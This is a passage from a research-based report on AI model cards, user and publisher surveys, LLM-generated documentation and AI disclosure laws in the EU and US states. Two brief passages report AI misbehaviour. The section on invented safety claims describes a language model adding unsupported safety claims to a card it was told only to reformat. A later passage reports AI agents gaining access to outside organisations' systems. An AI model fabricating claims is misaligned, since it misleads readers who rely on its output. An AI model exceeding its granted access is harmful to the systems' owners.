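r′ = r·u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

For popularity to explain less than 1% of the variation, r′ must be below 0.1. With a starting correlation of 0.62, that requires *u* to be below about 0.13, so popularity would have to vary less than about an eighth as much among the top 500 as it does among the sentiment models. This estimate is rough, because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship and the 0.62 comes from ranks, but it suggests that the narrow range is probably not the whole explanation.

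The studies also measured different things. A developer can make a card longer and more complete by adding code, training settings and benchmark scores without mentioning any risks. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, 96% of the cards had no information on bias, risks and limitations, so that section can't have contributed much to the correlation. Chae and colleagues counted only terms related to safety and governance, and false matches such as "capabilities" would weaken any real link. Large model families such as Qwen may weaken it further, because their cards can be nearly identical even when their download counts differ.

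Even the strong correlation doesn't show that documentation makes a model popular. *Model Hubs and Beyond* points out that developers may also put more work into a card once a model has attracted users.

### What popular models have in common

In the largest comparison, Wu and colleagues used their filtered sample of 66,909 models from February 2026 to compare the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80% on 31 features, then did the same with likes. Popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers, and they more often came with a ready-made citation.

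Most of these differences are small. Card length best separated popular models from unpopular ones, but in a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the popular model would have the longer card only about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also trained a statistical model on 26 of the features together. It identified the popular model in about 86% of such pairs, and card length contributed more to its predictions than any other feature.

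Judging by likes, people who publish compressed copies also seem to get little recognition. These copies made up 31.1% of the less-liked group but only 14.7% of the most-liked. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download compressed copies for convenience but may not see them as models worth liking in their own right. Someone who carefully documents such a copy may therefore get little credit for the work.

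None of the 31 features records whether a card discusses limitations or risks. Wu and colleagues checked 18 popular cards by hand and found code in 17 and a discussion of intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. They did not check cards for unpopular models, so the study cannot show whether discussing risks is associated with popularity. They advise developers to include a runnable example and links to papers and code, which their statistics support, and a short paragraph on limitations, which they did not test.

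### What users ask

Users' questions are more direct evidence of what they want. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, collected 11,278 discussions with questions from model pages on Hugging Face, up to January 2024. About 29% were still open without a single reply. (The paper's abstract gives 40.1%, but that is the share of open discussions only.)

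The researchers took a random sample containing 419 questions and looked for the section of the 2018 template where each answer would belong. A complete card would have answered 178 of them, or 42.5%:

| Section of the card | Questions |
|---|---|
| Model details, such as training method, licence and maximum input | 88 |
| Intended use | 38 |
| Training data | 27 |
| Quantitative analyses | 13 |
| Evaluation data | 8 |
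| Metrics | 4 |
| Factors | 0 |
| Ethical considerations | 0 |
| Caveats and recommendations | 0 |

Only one of the 419 questions asked for results broken down by combinations of groups, a kind of analysis central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal.

Most of the questions that didn't fit the template were technical too. Users asked how to run the model (82 questions), how to fix particular errors (41), whether new versions were coming (36) and how much memory or hardware they needed (19). The original template has no section for instructions or hardware, and Toma and colleagues recommend adding both.

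The 42.5% figure is probably a little higher than better cards could achieve in practice, because users asked 22 questions that the card already answered. Some users don't read the card or can't find what they need in it.

Toma and colleagues used software to sort all 11,278 discussions by topic and found 521 about running out of memory on a graphics chip. The topic closest to safety, how models handle sexual and other sensitive content, had 63. Liu and colleagues later found a similar pattern, with four of 662 threads about bias or content moderation.

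Forum posts probably underrepresent the demand for safety information, though by an unknown amount. Most people who post have already decided to try the model. A hospital that rejects a model because its card doesn't cover risks has no reason to post a question, and someone treated unfairly because of a model may not know which model it was.

### What publishers and users worry about

A survey can reach people who never post. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, questioned 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with models from the site. Each chose up to three main worries about reusing someone else's model:

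| Worry | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Performance does not match the developer's claims | 32.0% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Licence violations | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Hidden biases in the model's output | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Security flaws in the weights or code | 22.0% | 18.9% |

Users care about bias and security, but more of them worry about whether the model works as its developer claims. This gives developers some reason to publish honest test results, which also matter for safety, but less reason to investigate risks that affect people other than users.

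When a card lacks information they need, users search the code and papers, run small tests, ask other people or switch to another model. Switching is easy on a site with so many models, and a developer who loses users this way may never find out why. Only 8.6% of users found choosing a model hard, and 40% found it easy. Ajibode and colleagues credit this to users' workarounds and not to good documentation. Another possible explanation is that many users need little from a card.

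The survey also found that publishers and users gave significantly different answers about where to find 16 of 20 types of information. For example, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README file, while 42% of users expect them in a separate configuration file.

Some of the mismatch may come from the survey's wording. For test results, 65% of publishers named the README and 37.7% of users named the model card, but on Hugging Face these are the same file.

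### Why developers leave cards thin

Only 22% of the publishers reported complete documentation for more than 80% of their models. Ajibode and colleagues asked how often various obstacles got in the way:

| Obstacle | Publishers who answered "always" or "often" |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 64.1% |
| Technical complexity of recording every detail | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
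| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% |
| Documentation seems unnecessary for this model | 15.4% |
| Details of the data are proprietary | 12.8% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% |

The percentages imply that 39 people answered this question, so 64.1% is 25 people. About 7% of the publishers the researchers emailed replied, and those who did may care more about documentation than those who didn't. Secrecy is near the bottom of the list, though some large companies gave it as a reason for withholding facts from the transparency index.

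More than a quarter of these publishers often saw little demand for detail. The questions on Hugging Face suggest they are right about risks. The most neglected sections also take the most effort. According to Liang and colleagues, Hugging Face's user study identified limitations and uses as the hardest sections to write. A developer will probably spend a spare hour on installation instructions, which are easier to write and which users ask for.

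Some publishers lack the information they need to document their models. When asked what stops them from tracing a model's origins, 40% cited undocumented base models. Someone who fine-tunes a model can't describe the original training data if the first developer kept it secret.

The survey didn't list legal risk as an obstacle. The closest option was uncertainty about what is safe to disclose, which could also refer to security or privacy. Wan and colleagues have suggested that large companies fear publishing something that could be used as evidence in a future lawsuit. It is unknown whether individual uploaders share that fear.

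Thin documentation is also a problem inside companies. Bhat and colleagues cite interviews in which 45 practitioners from 28 organisations named documentation among the biggest challenges in turning machine learning into products. Without it, teams relied on hidden assumptions and lost track of why they had made key decisions.

Publishers and users also want different remedies. Users' top choices included a mandatory model card template, and one user wrote that "HF already has a model card format, enforcing it is a small step." Publishers, who would have to fill in the template, did not put it among their top three. They preferred standard names, strict version numbers and diagrams of a model's ancestry, all of which would help them manage their own releases.

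### Prompting developers while they work

Bhat and colleagues tried to change developers' habits with a tool called DocML. Many data scientists develop models in a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with notes. DocML is an extension for JupyterLab, a popular notebook program, that lets them write and update a model card next to their code. It prompts them to fill in the sections of the 2018 template, especially those on ethics. It also links the card's text to the code, so that developers can check a statement against the code it describes.

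Timing may matter as much as the prompts. A developer who has just chosen a dataset knows why they chose it, but may have forgotten by release.

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML in a lab study with sixteen participants. They report that those who used the tool adopted better ways of managing the quality of their documentation and thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical concerns. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and people in a lab may pay more attention to a prompt than they would in ordinary work. Prompts also take up developers' time, which publishers say they lack.

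Bhat and colleagues considered tools that write documentation automatically but argued that these inevitably introduce errors and biases. They wanted the writer to keep full control of the text.

### Can language models write the cards?

Roughly 754,000 models had no card in December 2025. At 40 minutes per card, writing the missing ones would take about 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work for one person. Automation would save most of that time.

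In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma's team tested the idea on 48 popular base models, each from a different organisation and with a card of at least 1,000 words. They removed the cards and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the other readable files, along with any research paper about the model. They told it to fill in a standard template, cite a source for everything and write "Insufficient information" where the files had nothing relevant.

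By the team's count, 26 of the 48 generated cards contained no errors. The other 22 had between one and three faulty sections, out of more than 30 in the template. However, language models judged the cards, and one of the two main judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written them. The researchers did not check by hand whether the flagged statements were wrong.

About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims the sources did not support. In one case, Gemini inferred a model's language specialisation from its name.

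Sometimes the sources conflicted. For OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, the generated card described audio input with 80 frequency channels, as in the research paper, but the configuration file specified 128. The model's developer would probably know which was right.

The generator also left different gaps from those in the original cards:

| Section | Blank in the original (of 48) | Blank in the generated card (of 48) |
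|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Preparation of the training data | 20 | 7 |

Gemini recovered details about data preparation that many developers had left out of their cards. But it often found no caveats, which may be because developers know them from experience and don't record them anywhere else. Many of the missing licences were probably in the cards' headers, which the researchers had removed.

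### Invented safety claims

The team also built a tool meant only to move the text of an existing card into the standard template. They instructed the language model not to add anything, yet it added or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations each had errors in 15 of the 48 cards, the most of any section. In ten cards, the model copied the template's instructions into the ethics section. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original card.

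The researchers consider such additions vague and easy to correct. But a developer has to notice them first, and one who uses the tool to save time may not read the result closely. An invented safety measure is more serious than a wrong dataset size, because a reader who believes the measure exists may leave out a safeguard.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of ten language models on 2,541 research papers, each about an AI model or a dataset. On average, the language models filled in more than 70% of the expected fields for basic details but less than 50% of those for ethical considerations. The best, an open-weight Qwen model, still omitted 21% of the fields in model cards.

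Language models also wrote the reference cards for this test, and people rated only a sample of 100. The scores therefore measure agreement with carefully edited machine-written cards. While building the reference cards, Zhang and colleagues noticed that three models produced very similar text on ethics, mostly because the sources contained so little about it. They recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

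Both studies used language models from 2025, and newer ones would probably copy figures more accurately. But both chose favourable cases. Every model in *MetaGAI* had a research paper. When Toma's team withheld different types of file from the generator, removing the papers changed the cards most. Erfan and colleagues found a link to a paper for only 13.5% of models with more than 100 downloads. A hobbyist's fine-tuned model may come with little more than weights and a configuration file.

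### When there is nothing to report

A better generator would help most when the facts are already in the repository and the developer hasn't had time to write them up. It could not infer from the files why someone made a model or what uses they intended, but it could prompt the developer for this information, much as DocML does.

No generator can report the result of a safety test that nobody ran. If a developer never checked whether a model helps people make weapons, the most accurate entry on the card is "not tested". An AI agent could download the weights, run a public benchmark and add the score, but that would be new safety testing, and someone would have to pay for it and take responsibility for the result. Sessions with outside experts and trials with human participants would require far more than a writing tool.

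The default wording of these tools could therefore matter a great deal, because software already supplies some of the text in about 30% of derivative models' cards. If the software inserted "not tested" wherever it found no safety results, readers would see a gap that most cards now leave unmentioned. A fluent paragraph about responsible use would make that gap harder to see.

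## Disclosure laws: who is covered and what changed

Governments can require developers to write about risks when developers have little reason to do so themselves. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do this, and California has a separate law on training data. These laws require the most from the companies that already documented their models best, and very little from the people who upload most of the models on Hugging Face. There is still little evidence of the laws' effects, because the earliest requirements took effect in August 2025 and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

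### What the EU requires of every provider

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models), wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations of training computation as a rough sign that a model qualifies. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B exceeds that threshold, having used 5.66 × 10²³ operations.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, gives each provider four duties:

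| What the provider must do | Who receives it | Does it apply to open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Document the model's abilities and limits | Companies that want to build the model into a product | No |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | No set recipient | Yes |
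| Write a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

Only the training summary has to be public. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for much more, including the computation and energy used in training. Officials who obtain such figures under Article 53 must keep them confidential.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and pass it on, and its developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A model under Apache 2.0 can qualify, but one under a custom licence that forbids some uses probably can't. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists appointing an authorised representative in the EU as a duty for providers based outside it, but open-source providers are exempt from this too, according to BDO's *Navigating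 the AI Act*.

Under this exemption, a developer does not have to inform companies that build on its model, even though they may have no contract with the developer and nobody to ask.

### Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times as many as IBM used for Granite. The open-source exemption then no longer applies. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the additional duties:

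- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing
- assessing and reducing systemic risks
- monitoring, reporting and dealing with serious incidents
- protecting the model against cyberattacks

None of these duties includes publishing the results, so a company could comply fully with the Act and still have no public dangerous-capability evaluations.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

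The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, the closest thing in EU law to a standard model card. The form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories may publish the completed form but don't have to. Under the safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where that would help assess or reduce the risks.

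Euronews reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Mistral and Writer. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either. They have the same legal duties as signatories but lack the code as a ready-made way to meet them.

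Mistral had no public safety framework in June 2026, which is compatible with its having signed the code. If it has a model above the threshold, it may have filed its reports with the AI Office, where customers can't read them.

### When the EU rules took effect

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. *Who the Commission is actually chasing* points out that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. This extension covers every model in the 2025 transparency index, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, so a missing training summary for one of them doesn't yet break the law.

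The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to "frontier models", which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Their heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

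Unlike California's law, the original version of New York's also had a cost threshold, covering models with more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, aligned the law with California's.

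Whatever its revenue, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. As the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, the report needs only seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
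- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

This is less than Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2018. It leaves out test results, training data and known limits, and a developer could fit it on half a page.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Giving worse answers to one ethnic group would not meet that definition, so these laws don't require the results by group that were the main point of the original model card.

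All three laws accept a model card or system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Legislators adopted a format that companies had developed voluntarily, so a lab that already published long system cards had little to change.

The laws differ mainly in their dates and in what companies must file:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
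| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement of ownership filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

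DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives SB 53's starting date, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the details of New York's law. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, which would give outsiders an official record of who is subject to the law's main duties. The New York law exempts universities' academic research.

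Illinois goes further than the other two states, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its audits as a significant step beyond them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Reviewers of safety reports have so far had to assume that companies describe their own work accurately, and the audits would be the first legal check on that assumption in the United States. But the auditor checks whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to repeat the company's tests.

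Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. Researchers could then compare companies without searching hundreds of pages, though the law sets no common list of fields. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

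### What companies tell only the state

These laws produce both public documents and confidential filings. By default, a large developer must send each state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. All three states exempt these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from public records laws. The public will get an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents, due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

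Companies may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

### Gaps in the wording

SB 53 might not have prevented the late and missing reports of 2025. Under the law, a company does not "deploy" a model if it provides the model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google called its first public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. It could argue today that such a release is not a deployment, although that would be hard to defend for a product open to the general public.

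OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. The law replaces the company's own definition with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which is harder to reinterpret. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much computation they use in training, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model has passed the threshold.

In California and New York, the fines for missing documents apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish the seven items but isn't covered by the penalty clause.

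### California's training-data law

AB 2013 applies to any person or organisation that makes a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one, including by fine-tuning (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). It has no threshold for computation or revenue. It covers systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid. The exceptions are narrow, such as those for systems used only for security or for operating aircraft.

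Since 1 January 2026, these developers have had to post documentation of their training data on their websites. It must cover twelve items, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- roughly how many data points they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
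- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law requires only a "high-level summary" of these matters. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law does not define "high-level," provide a compliance mechanism, or address trade secrets. A company that wants to keep its sources private therefore has a reason to write vaguely and runs little risk by doing so.

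### Who owes which documents

The table shows how these rules would apply to five kinds of release if every provision of the three state laws were already in force.

| Developer and model | For the public | For companies building on the model | For regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, closed model above 10²⁶ operations | EU training summary, AB 2013 statement, safety framework, transparency report with risk results, Illinois audit report | EU documentation of abilities and limits | EU technical documentation on request, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, ownership statements |
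| Chinese developer, open-source model below 10²⁵ | EU training summary, AB 2013 statement | Nothing | Cooperation on request |
| The same developer, model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | The same two documents | EU documentation | EU technical documentation on request, including risk tests; incident reports |
| Mid-sized company, closed model at 10²⁴ | The same two documents | EU documentation | EU technical documentation on request |
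| Individual who fine-tunes a generative model on a few chips | AB 2013 statement | Nothing | Nothing |

The duties mostly attach to the model, so even a frontier lab may owe little for a smaller one. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At the rate IBM measured on its own chips, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations:

6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip-hour × 2,100,000 chip-hours ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴

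OpenAI's chips may have run faster than the estimate assumes, but the total would have to be seven times higher to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 70 times higher to reach the American one. If the estimate is roughly right, none of these laws would have required OpenAI to publish its tests of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, as it chose to do.

A Chinese developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations loses the EU's open-source exemption and must give the AI Office the kinds of test results that DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published. Above 10²⁶, the American laws could also apply, since none of them exempts foreign companies. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state. Alibaba would count as a large developer because the laws include affiliates' revenue.

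The mid-sized company must write more documentation under European rules than the Chinese developer with the smaller model, only because its own model's weights are closed. The mid-sized company has no obligations under SB 53 or its counterparts.

An individual who fine-tunes a model falls outside the European rules unless the fine-tuning is very large. BDO explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Granite 3.0 8B, that would be about 277,000 chip-hours, or four years of continuous work on a machine with eight of IBM's chips. Typical hobby projects take hours or days. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for Hugging Face's users, adds that models developed for research have exemptions.

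SB 53 counts the original training run towards a fine-tuned model's total computation. But a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the law's threshold, so a hobbyist who briefly fine-tunes someone else's large model doesn't qualify.

AB 2013 probably covers someone who fine-tunes a model and posts the weights on Hugging Face. The disclosure it requires only has to cover the data the developer used, so a fine-tuner doesn't have to describe the base model's undisclosed training data. It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as a "system or service", or whether a Hugging Face page counts as the developer's own website.

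### What companies have published so far

The best evidence of compliance with AB 2013 concerns two companies. In January, the law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the statements that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted. OpenAI's is a short summary that touches on all twelve items, while Anthropic's goes through them one by one with more explanation. Both describe broad categories, such as public information and data from partners and users, without naming any datasets.

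Goodwin expects other developers to copy these two, because many had been waiting to see what the large companies would do. If so, the law will produce many documents that tell readers little they couldn't have guessed. The EU's summary may be more informative, because the Commission's template is where it asks developers to name large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most content.

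The main evidence on the EU summaries comes from enforcement. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Spanish blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that they went to more than thirty providers, and that one set was aimed particularly at companies that had published no training summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks. If the blog is right, some providers had still not published the summary, the one public document, a year after the duty began. The blog doesn't say how many there were or name them.

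The requests also went to companies with long system cards. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems during the summer. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, so the requests may also test the Act's scope.

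SB 53 is the hardest law to assess because no one seems to have systematically checked the reports. In a rough before-and-after comparison, Meta and xAI both published much fuller safety documentation in 2026 than in 2025, which fits the timing of the law.

Other explanations also fit. Meta rated the weapons risk from Muse Spark as high before safeguards, which gave the company more to explain. xAI had already published a card for Grok 4 before California passed the law. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and passed the law because their reporting was inconsistent. Since these companies were already moving toward more disclosure, comparing what they published before and after the law can't show how much the law added. The law's effect may be clearer if a company later wants to publish less and the law prevents it.

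The frontier labs were already fairly open about risks and safeguards, which SB 53 covers, so complying with it was easy for them. They had been very secretive about training data, so AB 2013 required something new from them, and Goodwin found generalities in the resulting disclosures. Wan and colleagues had expected little voluntary improvement on such topics and suggested that these topics might need stronger policy. Their scores predate enforcement and can serve as a baseline for judging whether the EU does better.

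### Voluntary reporting through the OECD

Governments have also tried voluntary disclosure. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through their Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security, governance and labelling AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

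The first twenty reports appeared in April 2025. They came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, several large Japanese companies including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and some much smaller organisations, so the scheme reached companies that rarely appear in reviews of frontier AI. But each report describes an organisation's general practices, so it can't replace a card for a particular model. The OECD also doesn't verify the answers.

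### A model card rule for hospital software

American health regulators based coverage on how a tool is used instead of on computation. In January 2024, the health department's technology office issued a rule requiring makers of certified electronic health record software to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, such as a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The facts included the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the maker tested it for accuracy and fairness, and how the maker would keep it up to date. The requirement applied from January 2025.

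This was closer to the 2018 proposal than anything in SB 53. It covered small, single-purpose models, and the information went to the clinicians who relied on them. It also had a means of enforcement, since software makers need certification to sell to many hospitals. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. By then developers had worked under them for less than a year, which left very little time to find out whether clinicians used the information.

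### Do thresholds leave out too much?

California's legislature defended its threshold as a way to track the most serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." A small company may not have the staff for a safety framework, expert testing and annual audits, and a risk assessment would be wasted on a student exercise or an abandoned test.

Chae and colleagues object that the European and Californian rules on safety disclosure apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively. They want baseline disclosure from every developer, whatever its size or popularity. Ordinary open-weight models are far below those thresholds. At the rate IBM trained Granite 3.0 8B, 10²⁶ operations would take about 147 million chip-hours, 177 times as many as that model took to train.

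Computation is also a poor measure of the risk from derivative models. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals and stay below every threshold, without having to run a new safety test. The California legislature conceded that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that further legislation might then be needed.

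The burden on small developers is a strong reason to exempt them from testing, but a weak reason to exempt them from disclosing basic facts. A developer would need less time to complete the seven items in SB 53's transparency report than the 40 minutes that each detailed card took in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Stating which base model it used and which safety tests it did not run would also take less than 40 minutes. A threshold makes sense for frameworks and audits, but small developers don't need an exemption from a short form.

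Even a short form would be difficult to enforce, since no regulator can pursue hundreds of thousands of uploaders. AB 2013 already nominally applies to many of them. Hugging Face could check for the required fields at upload, but none of these laws requires it to. If it did check, many people would probably paste in whatever text passed, as many do with today's template.

The thresholds may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Among other things, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.
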